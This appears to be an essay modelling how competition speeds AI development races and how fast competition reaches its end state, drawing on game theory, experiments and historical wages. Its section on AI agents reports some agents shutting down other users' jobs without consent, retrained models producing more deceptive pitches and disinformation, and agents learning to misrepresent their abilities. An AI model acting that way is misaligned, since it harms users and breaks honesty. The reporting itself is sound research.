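Adding laboratories makes the race faster. With two laboratories, each puts 11 per cent of its compute into research, and the race takes 28 months and has a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, while with four or five, each puts in 95 per cent, and the race takes under 15 months and has an 81 per cent chance of catastrophe. These figures assume that each laboratory has its own compute and that adding one doesn't by itself add danger. If each new laboratory does add danger, the others may do less research, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

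Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar result by another method. In their model, a fixed pool of resources is divided among the firms, and each firm splits its share between speed and safety. With more firms, a larger part of the pool goes to speed. They also found that if the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect a loss from building AGI. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, Dziuda explained that a firm that stays out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

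One remedy in Gan's model is for every laboratory to publish its findings about capabilities immediately. Each laboratory's research then advances all of them equally, so none can get ahead and they slow to the pace of the common rule. Publication would work less well in practice, because a laboratory that publishes late keeps a head start until it does, and foreign rivals can read the findings too.

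Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule. If one laboratory alone adopts the rule's research share, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, and this reduction is about a quarter of what a rule for everyone would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint, because in their model a firm that can credibly commit to going slower makes its rivals slow down too. But such a commitment is hard to make credible when each laboratory would gain by breaking it.

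More safety work can also make laboratories go faster. If every laboratory raises the share of its compute spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing laboratories increase their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. For the same reason, Gan predicts that the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety but sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

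### How far firms go when they can watch each other

In Gan's model, laboratories choose once and never react. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance their technology at the same speed, and each watches its rival and decides when to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The danger lasts only while at least one firm is still advancing.

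If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a threshold that Fudenberg and Koh can calculate. It is the first point at which:

growth rate of a firm's profit if it alone continued = hazard rate

A firm whose rival has stopped at this point gains nothing by going on, so it stops too. Each firm therefore knows at the threshold that if it stops, its rival will follow immediately. In one of their examples, the threshold is:

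T = (1/k) × ln[(b + c/2)/h]

Here b is the rate at which better technology raises the value of the prize, c measures how strongly a lead increases a firm's share of it, h is the hazard at the start, and k is the rate at which the hazard grows. Suppose b is 0.3, c is 1, h is 0.2 and k is 0.4, all per year. The firms stop within 3.5 years. If c were zero, meaning a lead brought no extra share, they would stop after one year. Firms may stop before the threshold, but in this example the leader continues for at least 1.9 years.

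Stopping is harder when news travels slowly. Suppose a firm detects its rival's stop at a rate ω, so that detection takes 1/ω on average. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues, and disaster can still strike during that time. In a case where the danger is already high enough that both firms should stop at once, racing for ever can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by stopping alone, if:

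ω < r·α/(λ − α + β)

Here r is the discount rate, α is the rate at which a firm's progress raises its profit, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit, and λ is the hazard rate of disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, r is 0.1, λ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. If their unit of time is a year, a race has a 63 per cent chance of ending in disaster within the first year. The table shows the effect of different detection times if a rival continues until it detects that the other firm has stopped.

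| Average time to detect a stop | Chance that disaster comes first | How far the firms overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.3 per cent | 15 days at most, on average |
| One week | 1.9 per cent | 5 months at most, on average |
| One month | 7.7 per cent | They stop eventually, but the formula gives no limit |
| One year | 50 per cent | They stop eventually, but the formula gives no limit |
| More than 15 years | Over 94 per cent | They may never stop |

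When detection is fast, the overshoot is at most of order 1/ω, so for very short delays, halving the delay roughly halves that upper bound. Each firm would like to stop second, but the advantage lasts only until it detects that its rival has stopped, and every extra day of racing leaves both worse off.

The limit is as long as 15 years because firms in this example will take a small chance of a joint stop, which is worth about eight times as much to them as racing for ever. If they were less patient, and discounted future profits at 100 per cent a year instead of 10, they would need faster news and the limit would fall to 18 months.

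Fudenberg and Koh also consider danger that continues after both firms stop, as it would if models already in use could cause a disaster. In that case, only a hazard that grows as the technology advances gives the firms a reason to stop, because they face a constant hazard, however high, whether they stop or not.

### When firms doubt each other

All this assumes that each firm knows its rival will respond rationally. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be a type that never stops. The outcome then depends on trust, the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational. With the numbers above and an average detection time of two years, there are three zones.

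| Probability that the rival is rational | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 9 per cent | Nobody ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| 9 to 17 per cent | Rational firms may all stop at once, or may race for ever |
| Above 17 per cent | Two rational firms are increasingly unlikely to race for ever |

If each firm thinks its rival is 50 per cent likely to be rational, the chance that two rational firms race for ever is at most 4 per cent. Even this little trust is enough to make an endless race unlikely, because racing is so dangerous.

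When trust is low, a modest improvement in detecting whether a rival has stopped could end an agreement that a large improvement would support. If the probability that a rival is rational is 8 per cent and detection takes three years on average, both firms may agree to stop at the same moment. If detection takes one year, each would rather wait to see whether the other has stopped, so neither does. If it takes six months, a firm can stop first because a rational rival will soon follow.

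### Slowing down while safety catches up

Firms in *Racing to Ruin* can't restart once they stop, but those in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed whenever they like. In the second model, a safety threshold, which could represent alignment research, advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below this threshold, so both firms could grow safely by keeping pace with it.

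With α and β as before, the result depends on the hazard that firms face above the threshold:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), firms race
- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety
- above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not

In the middle range, both firms would do better by keeping pace, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down. If α is 2, β is 1 and the hazard is a constant 0.3, firms race when safety advances at half their top speed. When safety advances at three quarters of their top speed, they may either race or keep pace, and at nine tenths, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

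Faster safety research therefore helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas in Gan's model more productive safety research makes laboratories race faster, which cancels between a quarter and a third of its benefit. The models differ because safety knowledge in Gan's model reduces danger without removing it, so speed is less dangerous for a laboratory with better safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms face no danger if they stay behind the threshold, and staying behind it sacrifices less growth when the threshold moves faster. Gan's version seems closer to current practice, since nobody can yet show that a very capable model carries no risk.

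Secret progress makes it harder to keep pace. If a firm can see its rival's model only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys it, a rival that speeds up in secret can build a lead before the firm responds. When the hazard is in the middle range, firms can keep pace only if the lag is below a limit that we can calculate from the paper's formulas. In an invented example, α is 0.5 a year, β is 0.45, the discount rate is 10 per cent, and safety progresses at half the firms' top speed. The lag can then be at most three and a half months if the hazard is 3 per cent a year, ten months if it is 4 per cent, and nearly four years if it is 10 per cent.

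Cooperation can survive longer periods of secrecy when the technology is more dangerous. When the danger is only moderate, a lag of a few months between a company's internal and public models could be enough to start a race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten this lag.

### How long an agreement can last

Countries that agree to pause also need time to respond if one of them cheats, and the time available can shrink during the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the takeoff model to a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader, which gets harder as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. That gives the leader time to detect secret work and restart its own.

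If both countries pause but keep building data centres, the follower could catch up faster each month. After two years, it would need less than six months to catch up. A shorter response time requires more monitoring, and in Gan's example the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19 of the pause. If both countries also do verified safety research, the agreement can last until about month 25, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about month 32. Doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start.

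The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China, which is much longer than any of these times. Gan's dates depend on assumed costs and benefits for each country, so they are no better as forecasts than the 18-month takeoff. But the response time shrinks only because computing power keeps growing, so a pause that also stopped data centre growth would keep it from shrinking.

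## Experiments on competition and corner-cutting

Race models assume a rule for how developers respond to their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han observed how people respond in a short version of the race that Han and colleagues had modelled. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each running a company. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid more in that round, earning 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.

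The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one in five chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but, unlike the loser, could lose all their earnings in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk would affect how often they played unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants played unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels. They did so 64 per cent of the time at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, a condition the researchers added after seeing how people behaved in the first two.

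They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that people matched their rivals. The odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had played unsafe as after the rival had played safe. Since people played unsafe 58 per cent of the time overall, this means roughly 67 per cent after an unsafe move and 46 per cent after a safe one. But the pattern could be a coincidence, because the search for it came after the main predictions had failed. In a regression that allows for some pairs playing unsafe more often than others throughout, the effect is less than half as large and just misses statistical significance.

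The evidence about falling behind is weaker, although the paper takes its title from that idea. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of unsafe play by a fifth to a quarter, but the result was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. When a player had just played unsafe against a safe rival, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play.

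If the 46 and 67 per cent are real responses to a rival, behaviour would converge very fast. In a group where everyone starts safe, 46 per cent would play unsafe in the next round, 56 per cent in the second and 58 per cent in the third. For companies that review their testing every four months, three rounds would take a year. But the share would then settle well short of the bottom, with about four choices in ten still safe.

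### What a noisy model says about speed

Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model with four strategies: always play safe, always play unsafe, start safe and then copy the rival, and start unsafe and then copy the rival. When players are very sensitive to payoffs (a β of 2 in the copying rule given earlier), the model predicts almost no unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90 per cent. The model best fits what people did when β is only 0.01 and players switch strategy at random 5 per cent of the time.

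Copying would be slow at a β of 0.01. When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, someone who always plays unsafe earns 50 to 56 units more than someone who always plays safe. Without random switching, unsafe play would then take about 35 revisions to spread from 1 per cent of players to 99 per cent, compared with about nine at a β of 2. When the maximum risk is 60 per cent, unsafe play earns more than safe play only if about a third of players are already unsafe. Even then its advantage is at most 22 units, so it would spread less than half as fast, and random switching would keep the population from settling on either strategy.

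These are speeds in the model, though. Each participant played only one race, so nobody could copy the winners of an earlier one. The low β mostly reflects how scattered people's choices were.

Other competition designs might also have given different results. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) had 45 research teams each design an experiment on whether competition makes people behave less morally, and tested the designs on 18,123 people. On average, competition made behaviour worse by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but the true effect varied between designs by about twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about 30 per cent of such designs.

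### AI agents that share a budget

Language models can play the same race, but they are poor stand-ins for people or companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in races with two to five players. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play could respond quite differently to risk and to their rivals, and adding players had no consistent effect. Models could recall the rules well but still lose track of the state of the race. Changing only the answer format could also change a model's later choices.

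*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave agents more practical work in 77 scenarios, usually run 20 times each, in which several users shared something scarce. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent running jobs overnight on a shared computing budget too small for all of them. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while a single agent serving everyone achieved 64 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 5 the figures were 12 and 32 per cent.

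The loss appeared immediately. In one setting, agents had only 21 minutes to place a joint food order or booking. Each episode started afresh, so the agents couldn't learn from earlier ones, and the results don't show whether experience would increase or reduce the loss.

Much of it came from poor coordination. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the joint orders, an agent often checked out before reading a message with another user's request. But some agents did behave like ruthless competitors. GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 never did so.

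Simple changes removed some of these losses. In a setting where agents booked urgent clinic appointments, three added instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for a single agent. An operator could add such instructions in minutes, but Paliskara and colleagues point out that shared workspaces may have nobody who can add them.

### Training models to win

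Developers can also make behaviour worse by retraining. In *Moloch's bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. The simpler of two training methods then adjusted the model to write more like the winning messages. It used each example once, in batches of 16, for a total of about 64 updates.

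The table shows the results of that method. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the model before training exceeded 50 per cent. The last two columns give the share of messages that another AI model judged to misrepresent the product or spread disinformation.

| Task | Model | Gain, in percentage points | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.1 | 0.9 per cent | 1.4 per cent |
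| Sales | Llama | 6.3 | 2.3 per cent | 2.4 per cent |
| Elections | Qwen | 2.4 | 5.7 per cent | 7.0 per cent |
| Elections | Llama | 4.2 | 5.1 per cent | 6.4 per cent |
| Social media | Qwen | 5.4 | 1.7 per cent | 4.0 per cent |
| Social media | Llama | 2.8 | 7.8 per cent | 6.6 per cent |

Deception usually increased but stayed uncommon, and the increases didn't closely match the gains in performance. In sales, Qwen became more deceptive but gained almost nothing, while Llama gained the most with little change in deception. On social media, Llama won more often while spreading less disinformation. The paper's summary overstates the trade-off by pairing a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, when the training that produced that gain raised deception by only 5.7 per cent.

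El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by facts such as age and income instead of a biography. Misleading sales pitches and populist election messages increased again, but election disinformation didn't change on average. They also checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. They had trained that model with their second method, which also teaches a model to predict what the audience will think.

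One short training run produced these changes, so deliberate redesign can be fast. El and Zou measured behaviour only before and after that run, so it is less clear how far the changes would go with more training. If every further run raised the odds of election disinformation by as much as the first, about half of the messages would contain it after 12 or 13 runs, or about a year of monthly retraining. But the effect could just as well level off, or customers and regulators could notice.

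Agents can change even faster if they rewrite their own instructions or copy one another. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios and revised their instructions as they went. They came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. After each round in *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), agents see what all the others did and earned, so they can copy a successful rule-breaker in the next round.

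### Selection among AI agents

Selection doesn't always favour selfish agents. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied large language models (LLMs) that are now long out of date. Twelve agents took turns deciding how much of their resources to give to another agent, which received twice that amount. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors'. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

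In each model's best run, the average donation rose 4.35 per cent a generation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.23 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o. How much the first generation gave also seemed to matter. Claude agents became cooperative in the three runs where the first generation gave away at least half of what it had, but not in the two where it gave 44 and 47 per cent.

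It is hard to tell how much of this was due to selection. The agents knew that the best half would survive and could plan for it. Vallinder and Hughes also couldn't rule out that Claude's new agents tended to write more generous strategies than the ones they had read, regardless of which agents had survived.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, designed an experiment without those problems. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their written instructions, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer. Another did not fine mistakes but charged one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) an agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with instructions reworded from those of one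 of the five most profitable agents. No agent knew the payment rules, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could plan or learn.

Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent where mistakes were expensive, and fell from 37 to 10 per cent where words were expensive. Wrong answers weren't rewarded in the second market, but agents that wrote less stayed in business longer and also made more mistakes. By the end, their instructions included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". In a third set of runs, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random each round, and accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. That rise could be due to chance, but it suggests that rewording the instructions doesn't by itself explain the fall in accuracy in the market that charged for words.

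This is good evidence that in 25 rounds selection alone can remove a trait that customers would want. If we treat right and wrong answers as competing types, wrong answers had a growth advantage of about 7 per cent a round in the market that charged for words, while right answers had an advantage of about 14 per cent a round where mistakes were expensive.

But those rates depend on the amounts of money that Pilgrim and colleagues chose. In the market with fines, an agent that is always wrong loses 400 units a round and goes bankrupt in the third. If agents had started with 10,000 units instead of 1,000, none could have gone bankrupt within 25 rounds, and selection would have changed nothing. The design of the donation game also limits how fast a strategy can spread. Newcomers take only six of the twelve places each generation, so a strategy needs at least two generations to spread from one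 agent to all twelve, even if it always survives and every newcomer copies it.

In a real economy, the growth advantage of a careless AI system would depend on how long its owner can afford losses, how often customers check its work, and how quickly they can switch to another supplier. The experimenters had to choose values for all three, so the rates they found can't be carried over to actual markets.

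## How fast past competition reached its end state

Pilgrim and colleagues chose how quickly a failing agent went bankrupt, but economists have had to estimate how quickly English wages fell back after the Black Death and how quickly similar adjustments happened in other countries. The half-lives they report (the time it takes to close half the gap to the final level) range from about a decade to more than four centuries.

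### Wages after the plague

Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved England's population, and real wages (what a day's pay would buy) rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, as Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) showed in *When Did Growth Begin?* A Malthusian model predicts this return if productivity doesn't change, but the whole cycle took more than three centuries.

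*The Logic of the Malthusian* defines subsistence in a Malthusian economy as the income at which births equal deaths. Above that income, the population grows, each worker has less land, and income falls again. Subsistence income can be well above what a person needs to stay alive, for example if people marry late or disease kills many of them.

The speed of the return depends on how much extra people lower the wage, and on how much a higher wage raises population growth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the first effect from the Black Death, which cut the population suddenly and, they assumed, left productivity alone. They estimated the second from English records covering six centuries. Together these give:

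half-life in decades = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − αγ/(1 − β))

Here α is the weight of land in production (0.54 before industrialisation), β is the weight of capital (0.23), and γ measures how strongly population growth per decade responds to income. The main estimate of γ is only 0.03. The 161 per cent rise in wages between 1270 and 1440 added only about 3 percentage points a decade to population growth. In the final version of the paper, *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), the half-life is 356 years.

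The estimate falls to 115 years if people worked fewer days a year after the Black Death. Their yearly income would then have risen by only 70 per cent, so the population must have responded more strongly to a given rise in income. Historians disagree about how much the working year changed.

Both figures are uncertain. In the main estimate, the plausible range for γ includes zero, and if γ were zero, wages would never return. If the working year did change, the range for γ corresponds to half-lives of roughly 75 to 210 years, holding the other estimates fixed.

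### Why the estimates disagree

Wages, births, deaths and population all affect one another, so comparing any two can mislead. Anderson and Lee (2002), in *Malthus in state space*, dealt with this by modeling all of them together, along with unrecorded influences such as changes in health. Using yearly English data for 1540 to 1870, they estimated a half-life of 107 years. Crafts and Mills (2009), in *From Malthus to Solow*, used a newer wage series and got 431 years. They found that low wages did not raise the death rate, and that the link between wages and births broke down in the middle of the 17th century. If they are right, nothing was pulling wages back after that, and a half-life has little meaning for the later period.

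Deseau (2023), in *Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World*, built a model in which income affects whether people marry, how many children they have and whether they survive. Its speed has a simple formula:

speed per generation = land's share of output × (response of fertility + response of marriage + response of survival)

For England, Deseau put land's share at 0.5 and took the responses from earlier studies. The responses add up to 0.31, and multiplying by land's share gives a speed of 0.155. The half-life is therefore ln(2)/0.155, or 4.47 generations, which is 112 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Weaker responses from the same studies give 230 years, and stronger ones give 64. The formula gives 91 years for Norway, 84 for Denmark and 58 for Germany.

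Deseau also measured the speed directly by testing whether income grew more slowly after periods of high income. Across several datasets, the most common half-life was about 120 years, with little change between the 11th and 18th centuries. In the published version, *Speed of convergence in a Malthusian world* (2024), half-lives for nine European economies range from 20 years in Sweden to about 230 in England.

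Madsen, Robertson and Ye found much faster adjustment in 17 European countries. Their VoxEU summary, *Taking Malthus seriously*, gives half-lives of 11 to 12 years, but also convergence rates of 2 to 3 per cent a year, which would mean half-lives of 23 to 35 years. The two sets of figures may refer to different measures, since Deseau lists the study's half-lives as 11 years for wages, 12 for population and 29 for income.

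| Estimate | Place | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| VoxEU | 17 European countries | 11 to 12 years |
| Deseau, 2024 | Nine European economies | 20 to 230 years |
| Anderson and Lee | England | 107 years |
| Deseau, 2023 model | England | 112 years |
| *When Did Growth Begin?*, changing working year | England | 115 years |
| *When Did Growth Begin?*, fixed working year | England | 356 years |
| Crafts and Mills | England | 431 years |

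Some of the disagreement comes from the data. Madsen and colleagues filled gaps in the historical record by interpolation, while Deseau used figures as they appear in the original sources. Random errors in old records also make adjustment look too fast, because a wage recorded too high in one decade will usually seem to fall in the next. Changes in the level to which wages are returning can make it look too slow. If better institutions permanently raise a country's income and the analysis misses the change, the country seems to take a very long time to return to its old level.

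A half-life of 12 years is hard to believe for a large plague. If 60 per cent of a population died, the population would have to grow by about 3.8 per cent a year to close half the gap in that time. Few populations have grown that fast through births alone. England's population didn't recover quickly, though this is an imperfect test, because plagues and other shocks kept reducing it until about 1500. A half-life of one to four centuries seems right for England, and some other countries may have adjusted within a few decades.

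A half-life understates how long the end state takes to arrive. Closing 99 per cent of the gap takes 6.6 half-lives, which is about 760 years if the half-life is 115 years and almost 2,400 years if it is 356.

### An end state that moved

English wages never completed that process, because productivity started to grow around 1600. It rose by about 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and by 5 per cent a decade from 1810. Steady productivity growth raises the wage at which a Malthusian economy settles, because population must keep growing to offset it, and people have larger surviving families only when they are better off. *When Did Growth Begin?* estimates that growth of 3 per cent a decade doubles that wage and growth of 6 per cent quadruples it. The paper suggests this could explain long periods of prosperity before industrialisation, such as those in Song China and the Dutch Republic. Once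 productivity stopped growing, wages would take centuries to fall.

Wages hold steady if the population grows at the rate of productivity growth divided by α. In 17th-century England, that rate was about 3.7 per cent a decade. Coal and steam then made land less important, and by 1860 α had fallen to 0.29, so the population could grow by about 17 per cent a decade without lowering wages. It grew by an average of 10.4 per cent a decade between 1740 and 1860, which was too fast for wages to rise much at first but well below the sustainable rate by 1860.

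The fall in α also weakened the pull towards the final wage, and the half-life rose to 240 years, or 560 on the main estimate. The final wage rose faster than actual wages could follow, and by 1860 it was more than five times what workers earned. Population growth was still holding down wages in England, but the economy was moving towards prosperity.

### The English estimate with shorter generations

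In Deseau's formula, the half-life of 4.47 generations comes from a response of 0.31, which means that doubling people's income makes the next generation about 24 per cent larger than it would otherwise be. Children are expensive, take years to raise and don't repay their parents at the market rate. The response should be far stronger for copied minds, because the owner of a copied worker that earns twice its running cost has a reason to make another one immediately. The table keeps land's share at 0.5 and changes the other two numbers.

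| Length of a generation | English response | Response ten times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 112 years | 11 years |
| One year | 4.5 years | 5 months |
| Six months | 2.2 years | 12 weeks |
| One month | 4.5 months | 2 weeks |

This illustrates how the speed scales and is not evidence about whether copied minds will exist. A generation here should be the time people need to build hardware for another set of copies. The right-hand column also assumes that owners add copies continuously. If they order hardware in large batches, they could build too much and push wages below running costs for a while.

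Each half-life halves the logarithm of the ratio between the wage and its final level. If the wage starts at a hundred times its final level, one half-life brings it down to ten times that level and a second to about three times. With yearly generations and the English response, the two half-lives would take nine years in total.

The times in the table also depend on land's share. If the scarce resource had a weight of one third instead of one half, every time would be 50% longer.

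### The spread of farming

Competition can also replace a whole way of life. Early farmers were worse fed and less healthy than the foragers around them, but as Assadi explains, they got more food from each piece of land and so had more people to fight for it. Foragers moved away, died or became farmers. After thousands of years, competition had reached an end state that few people would have chosen, in which nearly everyone farmed.

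Most of that time was probably spent on travel. Farming began in the Near East more than 10,000 years ago and reached Britain about 6,000 years ago, having advanced by very roughly a kilometre a year. A formula that the biologist R. A. Fisher derived in 1937 for the spread of a gene also works for farmers moving into new land:

speed of advance = distance moved per generation × √(growth rate / length of a generation)

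Suppose farmers' numbers grow by 2 per cent a year on new land, a generation lasts 25 years, and people typically settle 40 kilometres from where they were born. The frontier then advances by 1.1 kilometres a year and takes about 3,500 years to cover 4,000 kilometres. In a single valley, the same growth advantage takes farmers from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in 460 years.

Software can cross the world in hours, so distance would cause little delay in competition among AI systems unless governments kept foreign systems out. But with a growth advantage of 2 per cent a year, selection would still take 460 years. Imitation would be quicker. Foragers who copied farmers needed seed, animals and years of practice before they could live by farming, but a company can copy a rival's testing schedule at once.

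### Investors with wrong beliefs

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that natural selection supports the assumption that firms maximise profits, because firms that behave otherwise tend not to survive. The same reasoning suggests that investors with wrong beliefs will lose their money to better-informed ones. The investor case is one of the easier ones to check, because we can calculate how much faster wealth grows for investors whose beliefs are right.

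Consider two investors who both want their wealth to grow as fast as possible over the long run. One knows the true average return on shares, and the other is wrong about it by a fixed amount. The second investor holds too many shares or too few, and gives up this much growth each year:

growth lost = (error in expected return)² / (2 × volatility²)

Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly returns. The table sets it at 20 per cent, a reasonable figure for shares.

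| Error in expected return | Growth lost per year | Time to fall from 99 to 1 per cent of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 0.125 per cent | 7,400 years |
| 2 percentage points | 0.5 per cent | 1,800 years |
| 5 percentage points | 3.1 per cent | 290 years |
| 10 percentage points | 12.5 per cent | 74 years |

Small mistakes do very little harm because the loss grows with the square of the error. An investor who overestimates returns by 2 percentage points puts an extra half of his wealth into shares. This is riskier than he realises, but he also earns the higher average return of shares.

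Luck matters more than skill for a long time. If the two investors start with equal wealth and the error is 2 percentage points, the one with the wrong belief still has about a 31 per cent chance of being richer after a century. Selection also stops working against him if the share of his wealth he spends each year is half a percentage point lower than his rival's, because the saving makes up for his mistake.

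Faster copying would not speed this up much, because a trading program's advantage builds up with each year of market returns, and copying the program does not make those years pass faster. AI systems could fail sooner if they made many separate bets each day, because the advantage of better judgement would then build up over far more decisions. An investor who borrows heavily can also go bankrupt in a single bad year, which the calculation leaves out.

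### Why inefficient firms survive

Selection among ordinary firms has an extra step, because a more productive firm must also expand to take over its market. In many industries, the most productive plants make roughly twice as much as the least productive from the same inputs, so large differences in efficiency evidently persist. Customers may stay with a supplier they know, and the owner of a well-run firm may take the profits instead of building another factory.

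How quickly an efficient firm takes over a market depends on how much of its extra profit it reinvests. A firm that earns an extra 10 per cent a year on its capital and reinvests half of that extra profit grows 5 percentage points a year faster than its rivals. At that rate, it takes about 180 years to go from 1 per cent of the market to 99 per cent. If it reinvests a tenth, it takes more than 900 years. Firms can grow much faster with outside funding, and rivals can close the gap by copying the efficient firm's methods.

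Unlike manufacturers, AI developers can raise money from investors long before they make a profit, and they can rent computers instead of building factories. Many of their customers can also switch to another model by changing a few lines of code. A small difference in quality or price could therefore produce a large difference in growth. But selection would favour careless developers only if carelessness made their products cheaper or better in ways customers noticed.

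### Why company taxes didn't fall to zero

Countries compete for companies by cutting taxes on profits, which is often called a race to the bottom. The average rate across countries fell from about 40 per cent in 1980 to about 23 per cent in the early 2020s. Most of the fall came before 2010, and it has now almost stopped. At the earlier pace of about half a percentage point a year, the average would have reached zero in the 2050s. Some countries have also raised their rates again. Britain cut its main rate in stages from 52 per cent in the early 1980s to 19 per cent in 2017, then raised it to 25 per cent in 2023.

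Cutting a corporate tax rate becomes less attractive as the rate falls. Suppose companies that can't easily move make profits of 100 in a country. If the government cuts its rate from 25 to 20 per cent, it loses 5 in revenue from those companies and has to attract another 25 of profits from abroad to break even. A cut from 10 to 5 per cent loses the same 5, but the government would have to attract another 100. Small islands with few companies of their own have little revenue to lose, and several of them cut their rates to zero.

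Governments took about four decades to agree on a minimum tax rate for companies. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a rate of 15 per cent for large multinationals. Tax rates had fallen slowly and then levelled off, so governments still had a good deal of revenue to protect.

Competition over AI safety could go further and faster than tax competition. Governments usually change taxes once a year, in public, while a developer can shorten its testing at any time without telling anyone. A government that cuts a tax also loses revenue from every company it already taxes. A developer saves money by cutting tests, and only liability, customers and its own fear of disaster are left to stop it.

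### When competition raises standards

Competition can also push standards upwards. California set limits on car exhaust in the 1960s, before the federal government did. Congress later let it keep stricter rules and, from 1977, let other states adopt them. Carmakers designed cleaner cars so they could sell in California, and then had less reason to oppose similar rules elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect.

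Whether a carmaker uses the cleaner engine required in California everywhere depends on the size of the California market and the cost of making two versions. Suppose the cleaner engine adds $100 to the cost of a car, and a company sells a million cars a year outside California. Putting the cleaner engine in all of them costs $100 million a year. The company will do so voluntarily if designing and building a second engine would cost more than that. If California were a tiny market, the company might stop selling there instead.

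For AI, the outcome would probably depend on the kind of rule. Training a separate model for each country would be very expensive, so a rule about how developers train or test a model before release could affect customers everywhere. Confining a rule about what a finished model may say to one country costs much less, because the developer can add a filter only for users there. The effect could also spread faster than it did for cars, since a carmaker takes years to design a new engine, while an AI developer may release several models in one year.

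## What competition has done to AI developers so far

The gaps between AI releases have shrunk quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026, according to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026. The fourth, Gemini 4 Neon, replaced a model released on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

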